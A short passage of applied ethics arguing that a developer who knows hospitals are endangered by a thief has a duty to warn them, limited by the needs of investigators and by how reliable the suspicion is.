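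The lack of a named victim matters less morally than it does in court. A judge needs some way to stop a duty from covering everyone, but a developer can know that some hospitals are in danger without knowing which one a thief will attack. The thief's guilt also does not excuse the developer from helping, since several people can be responsible for the same harm in different ways.

The duty to warn has limits. A developer should not expose a spy or ruin a seizure that could end the danger, and it should not frighten hospitals with a suspicion it could check in an hour. It may also owe something to investigators who relied on its promise of silence. But before making that promise, it should ask how the people at risk will be protected in the meantime. If the investigators have no answer, the developer should refuse or agree to stay silent for a much shorter time.
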